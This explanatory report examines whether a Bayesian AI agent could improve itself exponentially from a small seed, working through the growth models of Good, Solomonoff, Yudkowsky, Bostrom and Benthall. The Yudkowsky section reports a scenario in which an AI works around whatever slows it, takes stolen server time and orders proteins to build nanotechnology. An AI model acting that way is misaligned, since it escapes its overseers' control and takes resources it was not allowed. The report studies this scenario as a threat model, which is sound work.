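# Could a Bayesian AI agent improve itself exponentially from a small seed?

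## The question and the ideas it rests on

A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns probabilities to competing hypotheses about the world, revises them using a formula called Bayes' rule each time it observes something, and acts on the revised probabilities. In recursive self-improvement, a system builds a better version of itself, which then builds the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research organisation Forethought, traces this idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. This report asks whether a Bayesian agent that starts as a small program, the seed, could improve itself exponentially, and what would stop it.

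That is really four questions, and a person can answer yes to some and no to others.

- Can the agent improve itself at all? A program that finds a quicker way to do its own arithmetic has done so, and even the sceptics allow this much.
- Can it improve exponentially, meaning by a constant percentage per month or year? One good rewrite isn't enough. The gains have to grow in proportion to what the agent has already gained.
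- For how long? Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and thirty multiply it by about a billion.
- From how small a start? The seed might be a few pages of code on one computer, or it might be a system that already has a data centre and a large part of the world's writing behind it.

### Bayes' rule and the agent that uses it

A bag holds ten coins, nine fair and one with heads on both sides. An agent draws a coin, flips it three times and gets three heads. How likely is it that the coin is the two-headed one?

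Before any flips the answer is 1 in 10. This is the prior, the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before it takes the data into account. Then comes the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. A two-headed coin gives three heads with certainty (1), and a fair coin gives them one time in eight (0.125). Now multiply prior by likelihood for each hypothesis: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the two-headed coin, and 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 for a fair one. The total is 0.2125, and the two-headed coin's share of it is 0.1 / 0.2125, or 47%. That share is the posterior, the probability after the data. With H for the hypothesis and D for the data, the rule reads:

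P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(D) is the 0.2125, the probability of three heads over all the hypotheses together.

If the agent flips again, it starts from 47%, not 10%. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) states the general rule that the posterior after one batch of evidence is the prior for the next. A fourth head raises the agent's probability to 64%, ten heads in a row raise it past 99%, and a single tail at any stage reduces it to zero. Philosophers call this way of updating conditionalization, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents it as a requirement of rationality.

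The agent also has to act. Suppose someone offers it an even-money bet on heads after the first three flips. It should accept, because the next flip has about a 74% chance of coming up heads (the 47% chance that the coin is two-headed, plus half of the remaining 53%).

An agent needs a complete list of hypotheses and a starting probability for each before it can begin, which is easy to overlook in the bag example. If someone had slipped in a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent gave bent coins zero probability, no number of flips would lead it to the truth. A lopsided prior over the right list does less harm because enough data will eventually outweigh it, as Rathmanner and Hutter note.

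Today's language models don't keep such a list. They learn by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network. People don't reason strictly as Bayesians either. The Bayesian agent is still worth studying as a standard for what a reasoner with enough computing power should conclude from a given prior and data.

### Solomonoff induction, the ideal case

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of artificial intelligence, proposed a way to supply both the list and the prior. The hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so shorter programs get more. This weighting is related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it, while the shortest program for a typical random thousand-digit number has to contain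 the number's digits.

Bayes' rule applied to this list is Solomonoff induction, which can learn from very little data. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) states a theorem about how well it predicts a stream of bits. The sum of its expected squared errors stays below a limit proportional to the complexity of the rule that generates the stream. If that rule fits in a 400-bit program, the limit is about 139, even if the stream runs to trillions of bits.

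No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Approximating it by brute force is also impractical. Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, considers a search that tries every program and gives the shorter ones more time. To find a 400-bit model, this search would need on the order of 2^400 times the running time of the solution itself, a multiplier with 121 digits. The same 400-bit world that takes few observations to learn would therefore take an infeasible amount of computation.

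Rathmanner and Hutter still defend the ideal as a "gold standard." They compare it to perfect chess, which a machine could in principle find by searching every line of play to the end, and which real chess programs only approximate, though very well. Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to agents whose actions affect what they see next, and it is also impossible to compute.

### What an agent could change in itself

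An agent can become a better predictor by way of its algorithm, its hardware or its data, and it matters a good deal which.

The algorithm is the agent's own code, the part it can most plausibly rewrite without help. Özkural reports a small example in which his system had to find programs that solved six simple problems. It needed 7,150 seconds when it worked on each problem afresh, but only 245 seconds, about 29 times less, when it gave higher probability to pieces of code that had worked earlier in the series. This shows a learner getting faster by using its own past work, though six toy problems are weak evidence about how far such gains go.

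Hardware means more chips or faster ones. A program may be able to design a better chip, but someone still has to manufacture it, pay for it and supply it with power.

Data means observations, which also come from outside the agent. More data is not always better, because a correct Bayesian update on a biased sample can make an agent's predictions worse, as Benthall (2017) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He counts the prior separately from the data and holds that an agent has no intelligent way to improve it.

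In the bag example, a better algorithm or a faster chip gets the agent to 47% sooner, or with less rounding error. To get beyond 47%, it has to flip the coin again. Real problems are rarely this simple. When there are too many hypotheses to check, the agent never reaches the exact answer, so better computing changes what it concludes as well as how soon. How much an agent can improve itself this way is one of the main points in dispute.

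### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

People often say "exponential" when they mean "very fast". Here it has its strict meaning, and it sits between two other patterns.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 2 a year | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Exponential: adds 20% a year | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 29.9 |
| Hyperbolic: 60 divided by the years left until year 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | no finite value |

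All three rows go from 10 to 12 in the first year, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by then. The exponential row keeps doubling every 3.8 years. In the hyperbolic row, the annual growth rate rises from 20% in the first year to 100% in the fifth. The first doubling takes three years, the second a year and a half, and the third nine months, and infinitely many doublings fit in before year 6. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the usual view is that the equation will stop fitting the facts some time before then, so people can work on these models without believing that anything physical becomes infinite.

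The human population has gone through most of this. Yakovenko finds in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* that it first grew exponentially, but so slowly that it took well over a thousand years to double. Growth then sped up, and from about 1700 the population followed a hyperbola. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended such a curve and found that it reached infinity in 2026. They gave the date as 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, at least partly as a joke.

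The day has now passed. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, gives the world population as 8.3 billion in March 2026. Yet the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* ("why the world is not ending on 13 November 2026 after all"), says the curve matched the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the real population fell below it only from about 1993. Birth rates had dropped, and there was no sign in the earlier data that they would. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom the Tiroler Tageszeitung also cites, says the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a permanent law.

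Exponential growth in nature always ends in some such way. Bacteria fill the dish or run out of food, and what looked like an exponential turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve. The early part of an S-curve gives little indication of where the ceiling is. On the standard version, a quantity that has reached 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its full percentage rate. Growth that has closely fit an exponential so far is therefore compatible with a ceiling not far above the current level or one a million times higher.

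The dispute over self-improving agents is about how far growth would go before it slowed, not whether it would stop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible limits: the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, gaps in the training data, and flaws in the starting program that stall improvement early. Some of these limits could lie far above human ability, while others might slow the agent before it became very capable.

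Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so "exponential" means little in this debate until someone names the quantity that is growing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess to show that the same progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on another. On chess's Elo rating scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of beating a given opponent, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds.

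### The main camps

Good, Solomonoff, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have all argued that self-improvement could speed up enough to take a system far past human ability in a short time, which the field calls an intelligence explosion. Benthall and other sceptics reply that a reasoner soon uses up what it can gain by rewriting itself, and must then wait for hardware and data from outside. Researchers who borrow their models from the economics of growth think the question should be settled by measuring whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth faster than exponential is quite possible for a while, but that growth towards a singularity is unlikely because each round of self-improvement takes some minimum amount of time.

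## The case that a small seed could grow explosively

### Good's step from design to explosion

I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computers, was among the first statisticians to argue for Bayesian methods. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, treats reasoning as logic plus probability. On this account, a rational mind uses Bayes' theorem to judge what it is looking at, then chooses the action with the best expected result. Good adds that a rational mind has to take into account the time and effort that thinking requires. This gives a Bayesian machine a reason to improve itself, since a machine that thinks more efficiently can reason better with the same resources.

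I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The idea is a little older than the paper. Good was already using the word "explosion" for it in 1959, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). In 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that automata below some critical size can build only simpler automata, while those above it might build successors more complex than themselves.

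Good's argument does not by itself show that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose a machine is 10% better than its designers at designing machines. If each successor is 10% better again, fifty generations multiply the original ability by 117. But if each gain is only half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never passes about 21%, even though every machine still designs a better one. Good's argument fits both series equally well. To reach the explosive one, he needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

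Good offers one reason to expect big steps. He thinks it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one by doubling the budget. This is a guess about how close superhuman ability is to human ability.

He also expected to start from a very large artificial neural network, not a small seed. People would teach it by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child, and it would have a multimillion-dollar computer and information store attached. He estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost around $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. His argument concerns what happens after a machine has overtaken people, and it doesn't explain how a few pages of code would get that far.

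### Solomonoff's equations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described the feedback loop with two equations. Money buys computers, the computers run human-level AI that does the work of extra computer scientists, and that work makes computers cheaper. The model is closer to economics than to the ideal Bayesian predictor he had worked out twenty years earlier.

Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on AI machines, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. The community grows by whatever the money buys:

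dc/dt = Rx

The other equation is about prices:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The left side is the percentage rate at which computing per dollar improves, so doubling the size of the community doubles that rate. In 1985 computing per dollar was doubling about every four years with c = 1, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733.

To combine the two, rewrite the price equation as dx/dt = Acx and divide the first equation by it. The x cancels, leaving dc/dx = R/(Ac), or Ac dc = R dx. Integrating both sides from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Since Rx is just dc/dt,

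dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Growth is explosive because of the c² term. If growth were proportional to c, the community would grow exponentially. Here a bigger community also makes each dollar buy more, so the percentage growth rate rises with c. This is hyperbolic growth, and for any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date.

Solomonoff gives the waiting time for three levels of spending. Integrating the equation directly with A = 0.1733 gives slightly shorter times than his.

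| Spending rate R | Years to infinity, as Solomonoff printed them | Years to infinity, by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The discrepancy of a month or two doesn't affect his argument. More strikingly, cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the infinity by only 17 years, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

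His preferred case is the middle row. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, about enough to match the world's creative computer scientists, would therefore have cost $100 billion. If prices kept halving every four years, the machines would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity around 2036.

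Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down as they approach it. He forecast instead that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even this cautious forecast needs the equations to hold almost until they blow up. With R = 0.1, the equation gives a tenfold community after 9.8 years and a hundredfold one after 10.9, only about six weeks before that point. By then a dollar has to buy roughly 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, an improvement that would take 52 years at the 1985 pace.

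He himself identified the weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. It had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee enough new technology for several more factors of ten. Beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

The equations also assume that A stays constant, so a given number of researchers adds the same percentage however advanced computers already are. Later growth models drop this assumption and try to measure how the difficulty changes. The equations also contain no delays, so a better chip design lowers prices at once, without anyone having to build a factory.

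In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that the model might be too cautious in one respect. A machine with n times the capacity of one scientist should do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share their thoughts in full detail, while human colleagues have to communicate in words. He thought this roughly offset a possible error in his estimate of hardware costs at the time, which might have been too low by a factor of 3 to 10.

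### Seed AI

Solomonoff's runaway phase begins with thousands of human-level machines, whereas Yudkowsky's can begin with one program. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) says he invented the term "seed AI" and defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and repeats this until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create new infrastructure quickly through nanotechnology (manufacture with molecular precision).

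So hardware was a limit from the beginning. On this definition, the program can improve by rewriting its code only as far as its computers allow. The explosion continues past that point only if the program has by then learned how to get better computers.

Understanding its own source code is hard for a small program, which raises the question of how intelligent the seed must be at the start. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach the human level over many rounds of rewriting. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) lists the assumptions that a self-modifying system without general intelligence could start an open-ended build-up, and that superintelligence could follow within weeks or hours. The list is for safety engineering, and its entries are bad cases a designer should prepare for. But Yudkowsky also gives his own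 view that an extremely fast takeoff is the most likely outcome. The minimum requirements for a seed, which he returned to in 2013, are a separate dispute.

Early attempts at self-improvement were not encouraging. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had done well in several problem areas but had failed to devise good rules of thumb for itself, though Lenat remained optimistic. A believer in seed AI can answer that these programs were below von Neumann's critical size. That may well be right, but until someone estimates roughly what that size is, no small program's failure can count as evidence against the idea.

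### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the question in economic terms, asking about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". A system uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more intelligence to use in the same way. The returns are how much intelligence it gains for each unit it puts in.

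He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, a surplus of six neutrons in ten thousand. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, so it grew by a factor of about 16,000 in the 28 minutes before shutdown.

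With k at 1.0006, the total takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons to double. Fermi had two minutes per doubling only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when short-lived fission products break down. For the prompt neutrons alone, which the fission itself emits, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain a reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether people have time to control a process with a given k therefore depends on how long a generation takes.

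For an AI, a prompt gain is one it can use almost immediately, such as better code or rented (or stolen) server time. A chip that needs a new factory is a delayed gain. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy from the reactor, since uranium isn't intelligent. He adds that the AI has an advantage over uranium bricks, which don't try to push the control rod back out, because a rational agent looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down.

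He then describes three positions, according to the size of k.

If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that most searches get exponentially harder, so each step in performance takes a multiple of the effort. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back log(w). Reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.9078, 6.9146, 6.9146, so reinvestment adds about 0.1% and then almost nothing. Even if each gain permanently sped up the work instead of contributing only once, ability would grow only as the logarithm of time. In this scenario, a million copies of John von Neumann would get only logarithmically more done than one.

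The best evidence Yudkowsky mentions for the fizzle comes from chess. Giving a fixed program exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains in search depth, and apparently in Elo rating too. But a linear gain in Elo would mean that each doubling of computing power multiplies the odds of winning by a roughly constant factor. Whether self-improvement explodes or fizzles depends on how much faster the improved system finds its next improvement, which a chess rating doesn't measure. The argument also holds the program fixed, so it leaves out improvements in chess algorithms, which had recently been much faster than those in hardware.

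If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". It would resemble the world economy, in which intelligent agents reinvest what they discover and which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Any one AI would contribute a tiny part of the total progress in computer science, just as any one person does. AIs would gradually take over more of the work and growth would speed up, but no single program would get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who expects the economy to eventually double every month to every year, much faster than it has in the past.

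Yudkowsky defends the "intelligence explosion", with the k for prompt gains well above 1. One of his arguments is from human evolution. If each advance in brains needed exponentially more effort, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. His other argument is that agriculture, science and computers each helped people make further advances, but people could never use these gains where they would matter most, to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so it should improve much faster than humans have. In his scenario, the AI would first use up the prompt gains in software and server time. By then it would be clever enough to design proteins, order them by email from commercial laboratories and use them to build its own nanotechnology.

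The argument about reinvestment seems the stronger of the two. It rests on a real difference between an AI and every earlier contributor to growth, although it doesn't show how large the returns are. The evolutionary argument is open to a different objection: the time natural selection needed to produce a better brain may be a poor guide to the effort an engineer, or an AI, needs to design one. Yudkowsky calls his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified" and gives a longer one that he says reaches about the same conclusion. He presents calculating k for an AI as an open problem.

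### Bostrom's fraction

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, brings the same considerations together in a single formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists being made more intelligent. Bostrom describes the formula as qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these two quantities. It can show what shape growth would take on a given assumption, but not when that growth would happen.

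The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. A seed contributes almost nothing at first, and its programmers do nearly all the work, so the early growth isn't self-improvement. Bostrom expects their effort to increase as the system shows promise and attracts money and researchers. Eventually the system may contribute more than everyone else combined, a point he calls the crossover. After that, any gain in ability adds substantially to the effort going into the next gain. This makes a small start more plausible, since the seed only needs to be good enough for people to develop it to the crossover.

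Now suppose that all the effort comes from the system, which devotes its whole intelligence I to improving itself. Let recalcitrance be a constant, q. (Bostrom writes it as k, but it has nothing to do with the reactor's k.) Then

dI/dt = I/q

Dividing both sides by I gives a percentage growth rate of 1/q, which stays the same however intelligent the system becomes, so growth is exponential. If q is 10 months, the system doubles every 6.9 months as long as the assumption holds. Constant recalcitrance means that each additional unit of intelligence takes the same effort to gain, while the system has more and more effort it can apply.

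Growth is faster in Bostrom's other worked example. He assumes that a constant amount of human effort has been doubling a system's power every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of better chips and software combined. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance is falling in inverse proportion to the system's power. If recalcitrance keeps falling this way after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The system is ten times as powerful after 15.5 months and a thousand times as powerful just before 18 months, when its power becomes infinite in the equation. At the old pace, a thousandfold increase would have taken 15 years.

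This example depends heavily on the assumption that effort was constant. If the effort put into better chips and software grew exponentially at the same rate as they improved, recalcitrance never fell, and the historical record supports ordinary exponential growth.

Bostrom discusses the possibility of rising recalcitrance several times in the relevant chapter, although Benthall says that Bostrom doesn't mention it. Bostrom writes that people often make the easiest improvements first, so recalcitrance rises as those run out, but that it can fall again, as when a jigsaw puzzle gets easier near the end. He expects it to rise eventually for computer emulations of human brains, once engineers have removed the worst inefficiencies. He claims that a fast takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance is constant or increases moderately, provided that optimization power grows quickly enough.

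His formula shows how wide a range "moderately" can cover. In the table, every system starts at I = 1 with a recalcitrance of q and applies all its intelligence to improving itself. The table gives each system's intelligence after a time of 10q.

| As intelligence I increases, recalcitrance | Type of growth | Intelligence after time 10q |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | hyperbolic | infinite already at time q |
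| stays constant | exponential | 22,026 |
| rises as the tenth root of I | slower than exponential | 1,024 |
| rises as the square root of I | slower than exponential | 36 |
| rises in proportion to I | linear | 11 |

If recalcitrance rises steadily in this way, growth is slower than exponential in the long run. A slight rise still allows a thousandfold improvement, which would be explosive enough for Bostrom's purposes, but a rise in proportion to intelligence prevents an explosion. So he is right that rising recalcitrance doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, but the outcome depends heavily on how quickly it rises.

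Bostrom's case that recalcitrance would be low near the human level rests largely on two unused resources, hardware and knowledge. A program that runs on a single PC could get thousands of times as much computing power for a million dollars, and customized chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred. He acknowledges that a program that already needs a supercomputer has much less room to expand this way. For knowledge, he imagines a machine that understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old does but reads enormously faster. It could master the entire Library of Congress within a few weeks, and would then know far more than any human without any improvement to its algorithms.

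That last gain is available only to a system that reaches the human level before it has read everything. Today's language models do much of their reading at the start, during training, so most of that gain is no longer available to them.

Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a dull person and Einstein looks enormous to other people but may be tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. A machine improving at a steady pace could seem stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range in a month or so. Superhuman ability could therefore appear suddenly without any acceleration, which gives some support to Good's guess about doubling the budget.

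He concludes that a takeoff within hours to weeks, or one of intermediate speed, looks more likely than one lasting decades, though he doesn't rule out the last. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists the argument among the most controversial in the book.

### The premise they share

The arguments of Good, Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all assume that a system can reinvest its gains faster than the opportunities for further gains run out. Good assumes this when he writes "unquestionably", and Solomonoff does so by keeping A constant however cheap computing becomes. Yudkowsky's argument requires k to stay above 1 for long enough, and Bostrom's requires recalcitrance to rise slowly, if at all.

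None of the proponents could support the premise with measurements of a program that was improving itself. They argued from the falling price of computing, from human evolution, and from the existing hardware and text that a new system could take over. These are reasons to take the premise seriously, and they suggest that early gains could be large, but they are much weaker evidence about the tenth or twentieth round of improvement.

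The models also lump code, hardware and data together, although a program can change only its code without outside help. Solomonoff's equations have terms for researchers, money and computing power but none for observations, and Bostrom's formula includes observations in recalcitrance. Observations are half of what determines a Bayesian agent's conclusions. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that a sufficiently powerful Bayesian would need very few observations, perhaps no more than a glimpse of a falling apple to start working out the laws of physics.

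## The case that a Bayesian agent cannot get far by rewriting itself

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall treats an agent's code, hardware and data separately and asks how far the agent could get by changing only its code. He concludes that it would soon need faster hardware and better data, and that it can't get either just by thinking.

In his reply to Bostrom, Benthall provisionally accepts that a system whose intelligence grew exponentially would come to dominate the world. He doesn't dispute that such a system would want to become more intelligent, but he doubts that it could. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives an overview of such criticisms and distinguishes doubts about the growth assumptions from claims about bottlenecks. Benthall raises both, with a growth model in which improvement gets harder and an analysis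 of Bayes' rule meant to show why it would.

### From intelligence to prediction

Benthall complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way, so Benthall looks at a narrower task, prediction, which statisticians understand fairly well. Many of the abilities that worry Bostrom depend on prediction, including hacking, which involves predicting how computer networks will behave, and manipulation, which involves predicting people.

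Benthall's central premise is that becoming more intelligent in any domain partly means getting better at predicting in that domain. This includes AI design, since an agent has to predict which changes to its code will help. He infers that if prediction is very hard to improve, there will be no intelligence explosion without outside help.

The premise is plausible, but it leaves open how much better the predictions have to get. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 even-money bets, each time staking the fraction of its money that maximizes long-run growth. If it predicts correctly 51% of the time, it will typically multiply its money by about 1.2, and at 52%, by about 2.2. The extra percentage point of accuracy quadruples the growth rate. So even a firm ceiling on prediction may leave room for large gains in what an agent can do with its predictions.

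### Four ways to predict better

According to Benthall, an agent that predicts by Bayes' rule can improve in four ways. For each, he describes a limit and a recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how strongly a system resists improvement.

| What the agent improves | Limit | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the calculation | The top speed of the hardware | Infinite at the limit |
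| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, because the agent cannot alter it |
| Data | None | Unknown |

Many statistical programs only approximate Bayes' rule, so an agent could inspect its own code and find a more accurate method. In the earlier example, a coin drawn from a bag of nine fair coins and one two-headed coin lands heads three times. An agent that rounded a fair coin's chance of doing this from 0.125 down to 0.1 would put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 53%. Without the rounding it would get 47%, which is the right answer, so no other method could improve on it.

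Benthall imagines an agent that speeds itself up by trying new algorithms and keeping those that it can prove are faster or that do better on benchmark tests. This works until the program runs as fast as the hardware allows.

He thinks the agent can't even begin to improve its prior. By definition, the prior contains the beliefs that the agent did not learn from data, so the agent has nothing to guide it in changing them. If it started with a good prior, it was "accidentally gifted" with the right beliefs.

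Benthall argues that an agent has to interact with the world to collect data. How hard that is depends on the world, so nobody can work it out from the agent's code. He doesn't claim that data is hard to get, and the amount of data has no upper limit.

He concludes that an agent would mainly need faster hardware and better data to predict better. If both become harder to get as the agent uses up the easiest sources, recalcitrance rises with intelligence and an explosion becomes unlikely. He expects many systems to compete for these resources, with none in control. He also suggests that people who regulate computing hardware and data storage may matter more for the future of AI than people who design algorithms.

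Benthall says twice that his argument is not decisive, once about the growth model and once about the paper as a whole. Yet he subtitled the paper *Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument*, and in the abstract he rejects the possibility of the outcome Bostrom fears. The body of the paper supports a weaker conclusion. Benthall gives reasons to expect that an agent will run out of improvements it can make by changing only its code, but he leaves open how fast it could acquire hardware and data.

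### How quickly improvement would have to get harder

Benthall takes Bostrom's formula and lets both optimization power and recalcitrance rise in a straight line as intelligence I increases:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

In the numerator, aI is the system's own effort and b is the effort of outside researchers. In the denominator, d is the initial recalcitrance and c measures how fast recalcitrance rises with I. If c is zero, growth is exponential. If c is positive, b and d matter less as I grows, and the rate of growth approaches a/c, so growth becomes linear. Benthall expects c to be positive because a system will probably make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest.

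To see what difference this makes, set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 1, and start the system at I = 1. The equation becomes

dI/dt = I / (1 + 0.1I)

The time needed for each small gain is the gain divided by the current rate of growth. Adding up these times, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* does for growth equations in general, gives

t = ln I + 0.1(I − 1)

The ln I term is the time exponential growth would have taken, and the rest is the delay due to rising recalcitrance. Reaching I = 10 takes 3.2 units of time, of which 0.9 is delay. Reaching I = 1,000 takes 106.8 units, of which 99.9 is delay. If the unit is a month, a thousandfold improvement takes almost nine years, compared with seven months at constant recalcitrance.

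The table compares this system with three others that start at the same level. In one, recalcitrance is constant. In another, it rises a hundred times more slowly than in the example. The third follows the standard S-curve, with a ceiling at 1,000.

| Recalcitrance | Time to reach 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 1 + 0.001I | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
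| 1 + 0.1I | 3.2 | 14.5 | 56.1 | 106.8 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.9 | never |

The second and third rows come from the same equation, and both end in linear growth. Growth is close to exponential until I gets near d/c, which is 1,000 in the second row and 10 in the third. We cannot work out d/c for any real system from Benthall's argument. If it is large, the system could go through what most people would call an explosion before its growth becomes linear.

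The S-curve row fits his four factors best. Its recalcitrance becomes infinite at the ceiling, as he says it does for accuracy and speed, but has only doubled when the system is halfway there. The system reaches 100 almost as early as it would with no ceiling. Recalcitrance that is infinite at the limit therefore need not rise steadily from the start, and the steady rise is what would prevent an explosion.

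When Benthall posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter made essentially this objection. The commenter said Benthall had shown that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which most people already accepted, but had written as if this meant it would not happen. In the commenter's view, the range around human intelligence is what matters, and a limit far above it is not reassuring. A second commenter agreed but credited Benthall with pointing out that recalcitrance can't stay constant forever. They compared mould growing in a fridge with a nuclear explosion, which both follow S-curves that look exponential at first but differ in scale.

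Nothing in Bayes' rule places the limits on an agent's accuracy and speed near human ability, and I find no good answer to this objection in Benthall's paper.

Other evidence suggests the limits of intelligence lie well above the human level. One commenter pointed out that a human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, and that ordinary human variation still produced John von Neumann, who was far more intelligent than most people.

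Another commenter argued that Benthall's conclusion requires recalcitrance to rise at least in proportion to intelligence across the range that matters, and that Benthall gave little support for this. The commenter is right about the lack of support, but the conclusion doesn't require recalcitrance to rise that fast. A proportional rise makes growth linear, and a slower rise is enough to keep growth below exponential in the long run.

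Even linear progress may not rule out an explosion, since progress that is linear on one measure can be exponential on another, as with chess ratings. Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units, but Benthall's own inference from "linear" to "no explosion" also depends on the units.

Another reply is that many small gains can multiply. One commenter counted about 30 levels at which an AI could improve itself, including its hardware, its learning and its code, and supposed that each would plateau after a fivefold gain. Multiplied together, these gains come to nearly 10^21. This calculation assumes that the gains are independent. If only five of the 30 are, the combined gain is 3,125-fold. Faster code and more accurate code may compete for the same processor time, in which case their gains don't multiply fully.

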